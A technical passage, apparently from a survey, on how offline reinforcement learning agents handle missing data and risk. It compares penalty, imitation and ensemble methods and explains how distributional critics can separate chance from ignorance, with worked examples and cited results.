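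CQL's penalty contains no measure of uncertainty, so it would have lowered B's estimate in the same way even if B had truly been worth 9. The HL-Gauss and C51 agents in Farebrother and colleagues' offline Atari experiments also used this penalty, so their stability is not evidence that a histogram protects against missing data.

### Moving the whole distribution down

CODAC extends CQL's idea to return distributions. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that a learned return distribution leaves out the randomness in the dataset, meaning the luck of which transitions someone happened to record. They therefore add a penalty to a quantile critic. In the version they analyse, each update takes the distribution that the bootstrapped target would give and subtracts an amount $c$ from every quantile:

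$$F^{-1}_{\text{new}}(\tau) = F^{-1}_{\text{target}}(\tau) - c(s,a), \qquad c(s,a) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

Here $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the share of the data from state $s$ that uses action $a$, and $\mu$ is another policy, in practice one that favours actions with high estimates. The formula for $c$ assumes the squared version of the loss. Suppose the data shares of three actions are 90%, 9% and 1%, $\mu$ gives them 30%, 30% and 40%, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The update then raises the first action's quantiles by 0.07, lowers the second's by 0.23 and lowers the third's by 3.9.

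The term $c$ does not depend on the cumulative probability $\tau$, so the update shifts the whole distribution down without changing its shape. The mean and the CVaR therefore fall by the same amount. In this analysis, how often the action appears in the data determines the pessimism, regardless of how wide the learned distribution is.

Ma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every predicted quantile ends up at or below the true one if $\alpha$ is large enough. The required $\alpha$ grows with the sampling error

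$$\frac{1}{\zeta}\sqrt{\frac{5|S|}{n(s,a)}\log\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ counts the examples of an action, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Four times as many examples halve the error. The constant $\zeta$ is a lower limit on the density of returns, which the proof assumes everywhere in their range. The coin bet breaks this assumption, since it never returns anything between 0 and 10. The proof also does not cover neural networks.

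In two of the navigation tasks, crossing a red region occasionally triggers a large penalty. The agent is a simple moving point in one task and a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, in the other. The data came from an agent that ignored risk and often crossed the region. In the table, CODAC-C maximises the 10% CVaR and CODAC-N maximises the mean. The results are averages over five training runs with 100 test episodes each, and the last column for each task shows the number of time steps spent in the red region.

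| Agent | Point: mean | Point: 10% CVaR | Point: risky steps | Ant: mean | Ant: 10% CVaR | Ant: risky steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that collected the data | −7.7 | −49.9 | 94 | −866 | −1,423 | 2,247 |
| CQL | −7.5 | −43.4 | 93 | −968 | −1,887 | 1,854 |
| O-RAAC | −10.7 | −64.1 | 139 | −788 | −1,247 | 1,196 |
| CODAC-N | −8.6 | −52.0 | 108 | −433 | −847 | 936 |
| CODAC-C | −6.1 | −14.7 | 0 | −456 | −687 | 348 |

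CODAC-C and CODAC-N have the same penalty and differ only in what they maximise. On the Ant task, the cautious CODAC-C had a slightly lower mean return than the risk-neutral CODAC-N but a much better tail, so the learned distribution seems to contain useful information about the random negative rewards in the red region. The moving-point result is less clear because CODAC-C also had the better mean. An ideal CODAC-N could at least have matched that mean, so part of CODAC-C's advantage came from correcting a failure of CODAC-N.

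The most informative experiment on missing data is an ablation that removes the penalty but keeps the quantile critic. Ma and colleagues ran it on D4RL, a 2020 collection of recorded robot data on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. With the penalty, CODAC scored 93.6 on HalfCheetah, 111.9 on Hopper and 111.3 on Walker2d. Without it, CODAC scored 12.1, 25.8 and 5.9. (In the main results, CODAC scores only 70.4 on the same HalfCheetah data, but the drop is large either way.) Learning the full return distribution did not by itself stop the agent from exploiting overestimated actions.

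In these tests on the standard benchmark, the agents maximised the mean, so the ablation does not show whether an agent without the penalty could have avoided failure by choosing actions by the lower tail of its value estimates.

The penalty pushes the critic's predictions below the actual returns. On one Walker2d dataset, the critic predicted a return of 40, while simulated episodes returned 370. In a version with random damage to the robot, it predicted a 10% CVaR of −128, while the actual figure was 265. Both predictions are safe lower bounds, as intended. But a penalised distribution is miscalibrated by design, so an operator can't use it to forecast how bad the worst tenth of episodes will be.

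O-RAAC, an offline method that also learns a quantile critic and maximises CVaR, relies on imitation for protection. Its policy has to stay close to the actions in the dataset, so it rarely takes an action that the critic has never seen. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, its critic predicted a return of 770,000 on a Walker2d dataset where the policy earned 118. CODAC and CQL earned 127 and 125 on the same data. Since the critic's estimates were so far off, imitation must have kept the policy usable, but the comparison doesn't include a version of O-RAAC without imitation to confirm this.

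Imitation works less well when the data come from poor policies. In tests with random damage, O-RAAC did fairly well on recordings from a single half-trained agent but badly on mixtures from all stages of training. It also scored lowest on the standard benchmark, averaging 20.1 over 12 datasets, compared with 52.4 for CQL and 60.8 for CODAC. O-RAAC and CODAC both learn return distributions, while CQL learns only a single number per action. Since CQL scored between them, how a method enforced pessimism apparently mattered more than whether it learned a distribution.

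Those scores are out of date. CQL scored 48.6 on one Hopper dataset in that comparison, but 88.7 in a 2022 rerun on a newer release of the data.

The tests with random damage also show that maximising CVaR can add little once a penalty is in place. CODAC-C had a better 10% CVaR than CODAC-N on four of the six datasets and a worse one on the other two. On one of those two, CQL, which does not model risk, had the best 10% CVaR of all the methods (1,344, against 1,159 for CODAC-N and 902 for CODAC-C). Ma and colleagues suggest that the mean and the CVaR are closely correlated on these datasets, and that CVaR estimates are noisier, which makes training less stable.

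### Disagreement between critics

Penalties such as CQL's lower the estimates of untried actions whether or not the critic is wrong about them. An ensemble can instead lower estimates mainly where its critics disagree. Suppose five critics all estimate A at about 5, and estimate B at 9, 7, 3, 8 and 6. The average for B is 6.6, so an agent that uses the average takes B. The standard deviation of B's estimates is 2.1. Subtracting it once gives 4.5, so the agent takes A, as it would if it used B's lowest estimate, 3. Subtracting only half of it gives 5.6, so the agent takes B.

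In 2020 there was a good argument against relying on uncertainty estimates in offline learning. Exploration algorithms also use these estimates, but they only need the range of plausible values to include the good actions. If the range also includes a bad action, the agent tries it and learns from the result. An offline agent can't correct itself this way, so its uncertainty estimate has to show directly which values it can trust. If the range is too narrow, the agent exploits an overestimated action, and if it is too wide, the agent rejects everything unfamiliar, including good actions. Experience at the time supported the argument, since penalties and imitation worked better than methods that relied purely on uncertainty.

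Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reversed that ranking. Their method, PBRL, trains $K$ critics that each output a single number and uses their standard deviation $U$ as the penalty. For a recorded transition, critic $k$ has the target

$$r + \gamma\big[Q_k(s',a') - \beta_{\text{in}}\,U(s',a')\big].$$

The method also creates training examples. It takes a state from the dataset, selects an action with the current policy, and trains each critic toward its own estimate minus a penalty, $Q_k(s,a) - \beta_{\text{ood}}\,U(s,a)$. As long as the critics disagree about an action, these examples keep pushing its value down. The penalty starts out strong and weakens during training, because the early uncertainty estimates are poor.

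On 15 D4RL datasets, PBRL averaged 74.4, compared with 67.4 for CQL and 67.6 for TD3-BC, a method based on imitation. Adding a fixed random network to each critic, which keeps the critics different from one another, raised the average to 76.7. As expected, the critics disagreed least about recorded actions, slightly more after a small random change to the action, and strongly about random actions.

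The ablations partly support the old argument. Penalising disagreement only in the targets for recorded transitions was not enough, even with standard regularisation or pessimistic initial values. Only the invented examples worked. Training those examples toward a value of zero was too pessimistic, so the disagreement did provide useful information about how far to lower each estimate. But ensembles also needed direct training on untried actions and a carefully chosen schedule to meet the higher standard.

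SAC-N, a method from 2021, uses the lowest of $N$ critics instead of subtracting a standard deviation. Its target is

$$r + \gamma\left(\min_{i} Q_i(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\right),$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the size of a bonus for keeping the policy $\pi$ varied. If the critics' estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest of 10 lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations below their mean, and the lowest of 100 about 2.5. The number of critics is therefore also a setting for how pessimistic the agent is, and strong pessimism is expensive.

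EDAC, introduced with SAC-N, gets by with fewer critics by forcing them to differ. It penalises the cosine similarity between the critics' gradients with respect to the action,

$$\frac{\langle \nabla_a Q_i,\ \nabla_a Q_j\rangle}{\|\nabla_a Q_i\|\,\|\nabla_a Q_j\|}.$$

If all the critics' value estimates rise in the same direction beyond the data, their minimum rises too, and the policy moves further from the data. When the critics' slopes differ, at least one estimate is likely to fall in any given direction, which lowers the minimum.

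Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that SAC-N's minimum is too crude because it treats each action separately. Suppose one critic gives two actions the values 10 and 0, and another critic gives them 0 and 10. SAC-N counts both actions as 0, but no critic supports that combination. A policy that takes each action half the time is worth 5 according to both critics. Their method, ERSAC, therefore defines a set $\mathcal{U}(s)$ of plausible values for all actions together and evaluates a policy by

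$$\min_{q\in\mathcal{U}(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,q(a).$$

If the set is a box that allows every combination, the result is SAC-N. The alternatives are the convex hull, which contains only weighted averages of the critics, and an ellipsoid fitted around 90% of them.

The difference matters most with little data. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, SAC-N scored 69 and the ellipsoid version scored 97 with 1,000 recorded transitions, where 100 is the score of a reference policy. With 100,000 transitions, they scored 98 and 104. On RiverSwim, a small problem that a table can represent exactly, the scores were 47 and 60 with the smallest datasets and 99 and 100 with the largest.

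The benchmark also varies the caution of the policy that collected the data. This matters for safety because a cautious policy leaves few examples of dangerous actions, so an agent trained on its data has little evidence for judging them. The ellipsoid version scored similarly on data from risk-seeking and risk-averse policies. Its average score differed by at most 4 points on any of the four tasks, which in most cases was less than the variation between datasets from the same kind of policy.

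Disagreement among critics is better at detecting actions with no data than actions with a few noisy examples. Chenreddy and Delage point out that their critics all learn from the same target, so perfect training could make them agree exactly, and the method needs early stopping or another way to prevent this. If the data contain a single play of the coin bet, which paid 10, every critic can fit that 10 and the disagreement disappears, even though one play is little evidence of what the bet is worth. One version of ERSAC counters this by adding different random noise to each critic's targets.

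The critics in PBRL, SAC-N, EDAC and ERSAC estimate mean returns, so the spread across critics reflects possible errors in the mean, not the variation in returns. Given enough data on the coin bet, every critic would estimate its value at 5, and these agents would be indifferent between the bet and the button. They can be very cautious where data is missing and still take no account of known variation in returns.

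### Extra pessimism in the tails

A critic that learns distributions and also belongs to an ensemble could cover both. DDAC, which Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, published in January, trains ten quantile critics. They object to CODAC's uniform shift because limited data do not affect all quantiles equally. With $n$ examples, the standard error of the $\tau$-quantile is at most about

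$$\frac{1}{f(z_\tau)}\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n}},$$

where $f(z_\tau)$ is the density of returns at that quantile. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 examples, this gives 0.13 at the median, 0.21 at the 5% quantile and 0.37 at the 1% quantile. A uniform shift large enough to protect the tails is therefore too pessimistic in the middle.

DDAC replaces the shift with the critics' disagreement about each quantile separately. The target for quantile $j$ is

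$$r + \gamma\,\hat\mu_j(s',a') - \beta\,\hat\sigma_j(s,a),$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ and $\hat\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that quantile across the ensemble. Suppose the critics disagree by 2 about the 5% quantile and by 0.5 about the median. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty lowers them by 1 and 0.25. The CVaR now falls by more than the mean, so the predicted distribution does become wider on its lower side where data are scarce. The extra width comes from the ensemble, though, and a single quantile critic could not produce it.

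The formula measures disagreement at $(s,a)$, the recorded action, not at $a'$, the action the policy would take next. Bai and colleagues considered a penalty of this kind for PBRL but expected little from it, since the critics' estimates mostly agree for recorded actions. It did not improve performance when they tried it. DDAC also has no invented examples to lower the values of untried actions, so in theory its defence against them looks weak.

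In its only test, a simulated inventory task, DDAC learned more stably than CODAC and finished with a better mean and a better 10% CVaR over ten training runs, with the best settings for each method. DDAC may not have needed strong pessimism here, because the dataset mixed an expert's decisions with random ones, which cover many actions. Data from a single narrow policy would be a harder test. Iwaki and Osogami also report no ablation of the ensemble. Giving CODAC ten critics, or applying the same average penalty to all of DDAC's quantiles, would show whether the gain comes from treating the tails differently or from having more networks.

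### One risk measure for chance and ignorance

Model-based methods learn to predict the environment itself, meaning the next state and reward, and train the policy on imagined experience. An ensemble of such models can express both kinds of uncertainty in one distribution. Suppose five models all predict that the button pays 5, and all predict that the coin bet pays 0 or 10. For a lever that nobody has pulled, each model predicts a certain payoff, but the payoffs are 9, 7, 3, 8 and 6. Pooling the models' predictions gives these figures:

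| | Mean | Variance within models | Variance between models | 10% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Coin bet | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Lever | 6.6 | 0 | 4.2 | 3 |

An agent that maximises the pooled CVaR presses the button. Without a separate penalty, it avoids both the bet, because the outcome is random, and the lever, because it knows too little about what the lever does.

Rigter and colleagues built 1R2R on this idea in 2023. The method draws possible next states from an ensemble of models and makes the bad ones more likely in the simulated experience. Where data are scarce, the models' predictions differ, some of the possible next states look bad, and the policy learns to avoid those regions. They report strong results on standard deterministic benchmarks and better risk-sensitive performance than earlier methods in random environments. The pessimism again comes from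 an ensemble, but of models rather than critics.

Mixing the two kinds of uncertainty is more defensible offline than elsewhere. An agent that can gather data should treat the lever and the coin bet differently, because pulling the lever once would resolve the uncertainty about it. An offline agent can't do that, and for a single choice only the pooled distribution matters. The distinction matters again if the agent will repeat the action after deployment, just as it mattered for batches of 100 answers from a language model.

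### Spread as a guide for training

*Value Flows* uses the learned spread offline for something other than caution. Its flow critic estimates the variance of the return for each recorded action and gives high-variance examples more weight in its own training. The weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\tau/d}} + 0.5,$$

where $d$ measures the local spread of the predicted returns and $\tau$ is a setting. It rises from 0.5 for an action with no spread toward 1 for one with a very large spread, so the most variable examples count at most twice as much as the most certain ones. The idea is that a complicated distribution needs more training effort. DFPO weights the training of its language model critic in the same direction.

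In an ablation on two tasks, a well-chosen $\tau$ raised the success rate by 60% on average. The full method also did well in 2025 on OGBench, a newer collection of offline tasks. On one group of puzzles, it succeeded in 87% of attempts, compared with 30% for the best other method. Errors in the spread do little harm in this role. If the critic wrongly gives a wide distribution to an outcome that is certain, it trains somewhat more on that outcome, but the spread does not make the policy avoid or seek out the action.

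The protection against untried actions comes from imitation. A separate network learns to copy the behaviour in the dataset, and the agent draws several candidate actions from that network and takes the one with the highest estimated mean. The *Value Flows* paper lists as a limitation that it is unclear how to separate ignorance from chance with the current method.

### What a single categorical head has contributed

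None of the methods covered here gets working pessimism from the spread of a single categorical head.

| Method | What each critic predicts | Source of the pessimism | Result without that source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | mean | penalty on untried actions | not reported here |
| CODAC | quantiles of the return | penalty on untried actions | collapse on three datasets |
| O-RAAC | quantiles of the return | imitation | not reported here |
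| DDAC | quantiles of the return | ensemble disagreement | not reported |
| PBRL | mean | ensemble disagreement and invented examples | failure without the invented examples |
| SAC-N, EDAC, ERSAC | mean | ensemble disagreement | not reported here |
| *Value Flows* | return distribution by flow matching | imitation | not reported |

C51 is a baseline in the *Value Flows* experiments. Its success rate was between 0% and 4% on each of the five groups of OGBench tasks without images. On a set of robot-hand tasks from D4RL, C51 and plain imitation both scored 48, while *Value Flows* scored 50. These agents judged actions by their mean estimated returns, so the results are weak evidence about whether C51's lower tail could have protected them.

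A direct test would take little compute. It would train C51 on a dataset with known gaps, without a penalty, imitation or an ensemble, and compare an agent that acts on the mean with one that acts on the 10% CVaR. The dataset should include a gamble with many recorded outcomes and an action that nobody took. CODAC-C's results on the Ant task suggest that the cautious agent could learn to avoid the gamble. Whether it avoided the missing action would depend on whatever histogram the network happened to produce for it.

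## Tests on unfamiliar inputs, and methods that add the missing uncertainty

When an action is far enough from the training data, the softmax usually puts nearly all the probability on one bin, so the network's histogram is narrowest for the actions the agent knows least about.

### Why the histogram narrows away from the data

The cross-entropy loss is an average over the $N$ training inputs:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i q_i(x_n)\,\log p_i(x_n).$$

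The only inputs in this formula are the $x_n$. Two networks that output the same histograms on the data therefore have the same loss, even if one outputs a flat histogram everywhere else and the other outputs a spike. The smoothing in HL-Gauss doesn't change this, because it sets the width of the targets and there are no targets outside the data.

For many networks one can say more. ReLU units, the most common building block, pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each. A straight line leading away from the data crosses only finitely many regions, so beyond some point every bin's raw score changes at a constant rate. At distance $t$ along the line,

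$$l_i(t) = a_i + b_i t, \qquad \frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(a_i - a_j) + (b_i - b_j)t}.$$

The probability of the bin with the largest slope $b_i$ grows exponentially relative to that of every other bin, and tends to 1 unless another bin has exactly the same slope. Suppose the bins are 0, 5 and 10, the probabilities at the edge of the data are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and the slopes are −0.2, 0 and 0.2.

| Distance from the data | Probability of 10 | Mean | Standard deviation | 10% CVaR |
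|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 8.8 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 9.8 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| 40 | 0.999 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.0 |

An agent that maximises CVaR would choose the most distant input, or avoid it if the slopes were reversed, but the data support neither choice.

A quantile head behaves differently because it outputs returns directly, with no softmax. Far from the data, each quantile changes linearly with its own slope, so the gap between two quantiles grows without limit unless their slopes match. The predicted distribution therefore tends to widen, as it should, but training does not set those slopes either, so the rate of widening is arbitrary. The quantiles may also cross, which puts the "5% quantile" above the "95% quantile".

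The range of the bins still limits how wrong a categorical head's mean can be, as it does in offline learning, but a quantile head has no such limit.

The collapse to one bin happens at large distances from the data, which some inputs never reach. Pixel brightness, for example, has a maximum. Some networks also contain normalisation layers that stop the raw scores from growing. In these cases the histogram may keep some width, but the loss still does not train it to become wider than it was on the data.

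### What small tests found

In *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2023) fitted a categorical and a quantile head to the same few points of a one-dimensional regression problem. The two heads' predicted distributions differed visibly where training points were sparse.

Their second test used deep sea, a grid in which only one exact sequence of moves leads to the reward. An existing exploration method adds the variance of a quantile head to the value of each action. It relies on unfamiliar actions having high variance, which leads the agent to try them. Zanger and colleagues replaced the quantile head with C51 and counted the states the agent had visited after 500 episodes, across 100 training runs. They concluded that C51 did not give high variance to unseen states and actions, and that using its variance to guide exploration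 was counterproductive.

*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, 2026) includes a later version of the test. The agents received no reward and always took the action with the highest variance, skewness or kurtosis. For all three statistics, the type of head strongly affected how much of the grid the agent explored. Without rewards the true return is zero everywhere, so randomness in the returns cannot have caused these differences.

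In Deep sea, the network probably outputs narrow histograms on unvisited squares because it was trained to do so on visited ones, and all squares share most of its weights. The collapse at large distances is a less likely explanation, because the input only marks the agent's square on the grid, so a new square is not far from the old ones in any useful sense.

Quantile heads don't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs either. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) includes a synthetic problem in which the outcomes cluster around 0 and 1, and the true distribution becomes noise beyond the training range. An ordinary quantile network failed to identify inputs beyond that range as unfamiliar. This was supervised learning with fixed labels, which is easier than learning values from bootstrapped targets.

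### Splitting the spread of an ensemble

The usual repair is to train several distributional heads from different starting weights. Each head describes chance, and the differences between heads describe ignorance. If member $k$ predicts mean $\mu_k$ and variance $v_k$, the variance of the pooled prediction is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_k[v_k]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_k(\mu_k)}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

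Suppose two ensemble members predict means of 1 and 5, each with a variance of 4. The uncertainty due to chance is the average of their variances, which is 4, and the uncertainty due to ignorance is the variance of their means, which is also 4. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* uses this split, which is the natural one for an agent that cares about means.

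The formula can miss disagreement that matters to an agent that cares about the tail. Suppose one member predicts 5 with certainty, like the button, and the other predicts 0 or 10 with equal probability, like the coin bet. The two means are equal, so the formula gives zero ignorance, even though the 10% CVaR is 5 under the first member and 0 under the second.

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the variance quantile by quantile instead. If $y_i(\theta)$ is the $i$-th quantile predicted by a network with weights $\theta$, then

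$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i]\big).$$

The two parts again add up to the total.

| Predictions of the two members | Average variance | Variance of means | Aleatoric, by quantile | Epistemic, by quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape, means 1 and 5, variance 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
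| Certain 5; 0 or 10 | 12.5 | 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The second row also shows why one network's spread is a poor measure of chance. Clements and colleagues prove that the variance of a single network's quantiles is a biased estimate of the aleatoric part. Combining the two ways of splitting the total gives the size of the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_i(y_i)\big] = \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} + \Big(\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} - \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}_i[y_i]\big)\Big).$$

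The term in large brackets is the disagreement about the distribution's shape rather than its mean. It is never negative, so on average one network's estimate of randomness includes some uncertainty that is due to lack of knowledge. In the second row this is 6.25, half of the 12.5.

These quantities are averages over all the networks that fit the data, which nobody can train. Clements and colleagues estimate them from two networks, $A$ and $B$:

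$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i^A - y_i^B)^2\big], \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Cov}_i\big(y_i^A,\, y_i^B\big).$$

For the pair with means 1 and 5, this formula gives 8 for ignorance instead of 4. It corrects for the tendency of two networks drawn from a larger population to understate that population's variance. The estimates are right on average, but the estimate from any one pair can be far off.

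On a toy regression problem with 50 quantiles, the epistemic estimate was small near the data and large far from it, while the aleatoric estimate matched the noise. The main test was a small grid with a cliff. The path along the ledge has an expected return of 4.8, but wind has a 5% chance of knocking the agent off at each ledge square. The safe path always returns 4. The cautious agents subtract half the estimated aleatoric standard deviation, so they choose the safe path once they estimate the risky path's deviation to be at least 1.6 higher.

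Across 30 training runs, both cautious versions learned to take the safe path. The version that used the variance of a single set of quantiles took longer and fell more often, because it overestimated the randomness of paths it had not yet learned about. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty prevented some accidents, but it requires two networks in addition to the one that estimates values.

The agent in this test avoids randomness in outcomes but seeks out epistemic uncertainty, meaning situations it knows little about, because it is still learning and needs to explore. Most methods in this area are also designed to guide exploration. A cautious agent used after training would have to subtract the epistemic term instead, and a method that guides exploration well may not be accurate enough for that.

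The formulas also work for categorical heads, since one can read quantiles off a histogram, but Clements and colleagues tested only quantile heads. An ensemble of categorical heads works if its members collapse to different bins away from the data, because they then disagree. But if values in the data rise steadily in some direction, every member learns that trend, and far enough along it every member puts its probability on the top bin. Their disagreement then falls to zero, so the limited range that prevents absurd values can also hide the ensemble's uncertainty. Quantile heads that have learned the same trend continue along slightly different lines, so their disagreement keeps growing.

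### Members that agree and are wrong

Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022), in *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, propose using disagreement between quantile critics as an alarm after deployment. All the critics learn from the same target, the average of the ensemble's predictions at the next state. They converge to that target for familiar actions, so a large disagreement means the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. The method scored higher than the standard version of its base algorithm on robot control and power-grid tasks, but needed more training steps. The size of the disagreement also depends on how widely the designer chooses to vary the initial weights, so an alarm threshold that suits one ensemble may not suit another. Hoel, Wolff and Laine combined quantile networks into an ensemble for autonomous driving in 2023, and Zanger and colleagues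 list it among the methods that measure both kinds of risk.

Shared targets make training more stable, but they limit what disagreement can detect. As Zanger explains, every member may fit the target perfectly while the target is wrong. Disagreement then measures only how well the members have learned this one step. Suppose a well-known corridor leads, ten steps later, to a room that the agent has never entered. The members' predictions for the room are guesses, but they all learn the same average of those guesses, so they agree completely at the entrance to the corridor. Their disagreement there leaves out uncertainty about later steps, much as one-step HL-Gauss leaves out risk from later steps.

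Zanger's remedy is to pass the disagreement back as if it were a reward. If $w(s,a)$ is the average 1-Wasserstein distance between the members' predictions, a further set of networks learns

$$b(s,a) = w(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[b(s',a')\big].$$

With a disagreement of 8 in the room, none before it and $\gamma = 0.99$, $b$ is about 7.2 at the entrance. Under suitable conditions, $b$ is an upper bound on the distance between the learned distribution and the one that exact updates would reach. Exploring agents add $b$ to the value. Subtracting $b$ instead gives a cautious lower estimate of the value, because the means of two distributions differ by at most the distance between the distributions. For the 10% CVaR, the error can again be up to ten times as large.

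Alternatively, each member can have its own target, so that differences between members propagate back to earlier states by themselves. This loses the stability of shared targets and their protection against overestimation.

Disagreement also misses errors that all members share. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, add the distance from the target to their measure of ignorance. They start from the average squared error of all quantiles in all members, which splits into three parts:

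$$\mathbb{E}_{i,\theta}\big[(y - y_i(\theta))^2\big] = (y - \bar y)^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} + \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}},$$

where $y$ is the target and $\bar y$ the average of all predictions. If every member predicts a certain 5 and the target is 9, the disagreement is zero but the first part is 16. They count the first two parts as epistemic and use the result to decide which past experiences the agent should study again, which improved scores across the 57 standard Atari games. Only recorded experiences have a target, however. An agent deciding whether to try a new action has nothing to compare its predictions with.

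### Two kinds of head in one ensemble

Zanger and colleagues built an agent, PE-DQN, with one categorical head and one quantile head. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the distance between them. Two more networks pass this distance back from later states, so the agent needs four networks in total. Two of the methods they compared it with use ensembles of 20.

Such a small number of heads may be enough because they extrapolate differently. Far from the data, the categorical head's mean stays within its support, while the quantile head's mean usually goes outside that range, so the two must eventually disagree even if both have learned the same trend.

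On deep sea grids of up to 100 by 100 squares, PE-DQN went through roughly half as many unrewarded episodes as the other methods (the median of ten runs). Versions with two quantile heads or two C51 heads did much worse, as did a version that used both kinds of head but did not pass the disagreement back. In the thesis, Zanger also tested PE-DQN in a maze seen from a first-person view, where it was the only method to find the target object in all ten runs of all three versions of the task.

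The drawback is that some disagreement remains however much data the agent collects. In the earlier two-hot example, a categorical head splits a sure return of 1.4 between the bins at 1.0 and 1.5, while a quantile head puts it all on 1.4, so the distance between them stays at 0.16. Zanger proves that this remaining disagreement shrinks as the number of bins and quantiles grows. An exploring agent can tolerate it, but a cautious agent would always apply a small penalty to actions it knows perfectly well.

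### A count for every bin

Antonov and Dayan (2024), in *Exploring Uncertainty in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, add ignorance to the histogram directly. Like the planner CATSO, their method keeps a count $\alpha_i$ for every bin. Together these counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over histograms. The average histogram has $p_i = \alpha_i/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the counts. The uncertainty about the value then has a simple form:

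$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{value}) = \frac{\text{variance of the average histogram}}{\alpha_0 + 1}.$$

The width of the histogram describes chance, and the total count determines how much of that width also reflects doubt about the mean. Together, they are enough to distinguish the button, the coin bet and the lever. Suppose each option starts with a count of 1 on each of the returns 0, 5 and 10, and the agent has tried the button and the coin bet a thousand times each, observing the full return every time.

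| | Counts on 0, 5, 10 | Standard deviation of the return | Standard deviation of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 1, 1001, 1 | 0.2 | 0.007 |
| Coin bet | 501, 1, 501 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| Lever, never pulled | 1, 1, 1 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

The coin bet and the lever have histograms of similar width, but the agent's uncertainty about the lever's value is about 13 times its uncertainty about the coin bet's value.

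With bootstrapped targets the agent doesn't observe full returns, so Antonov and Dayan average over the possible outcomes in the next state's histogram and then find the Dirichlet distribution closest to the result. Each update goes through all pairs of bins and ends with a numerical search, so it takes far more computation than an ordinary C51 update.

They tested the method on a nine-state environment with two loops, one of which ends in a reward whose distribution has two peaks. Each agent chose actions by their value plus the value of perfect information, meaning the expected gain from learning an action's true value before deciding. An ordinary categorical learner can calculate this gain only from its return distribution. If a sure alternative pays 6, it treats the coin bet as having a 50% chance of being worth 10, so it values information at 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, even after a million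 plays. In the experiment, the Bayesian learner's estimate of the value of information fell to nearly zero, as it should, while the ordinary learner's stayed high.

The better estimates did not produce better behaviour. Averaged over 40 versions of the environment, the Bayesian learner took the best route in 84% of episodes, while the ordinary learner took it in 93%. Antonov and Dayan think the task was too easy to show a difference. The Bayesian learner's total reward over the second half of training was slightly higher (2,378 against 2,360), but that gap is tiny compared with the variation between environments.

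A table makes unfamiliar actions easy to recognise because each action has its own counts, which stay at their starting values until the agent tries that action. With images or sensor readings, a neural network would have to produce the counts, and the loss would again not constrain them for inputs outside the data.

*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) gives the head a different target. It trains an ensemble of models of the environment, and a quantile head learns how the value varies across the models, with chance averaged out. This distribution would be a spike at 5 for the coin bet and wide for the lever, so the same output format can describe either kind of uncertainty, depending on the targets. The paper reports clear gains over an ensemble of critics on continuous control tasks. The theory behind the method assumes that no state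 comes up twice in an episode. An agent that must avoid both kinds of danger would also need a second head for chance.

### A Bayesian last layer

*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* has a repair for histogram heads that needs only one network. It treats the weights of the last layer as uncertain, with a bell curve around each. The bins' raw scores then have a mean $m_i$ and a shared variance $s^2$, which depends on the input. The method shrinks the scores before applying the softmax:

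$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

A large $s^2$ flattens the histogram. To make $s^2$ large for unfamiliar inputs, the method restricts the earlier layers so that inputs that are far apart stay far apart inside the network. The paper proves that $s^2$ then grows at least as fast as the square of the distance from the data, once that distance is large enough.

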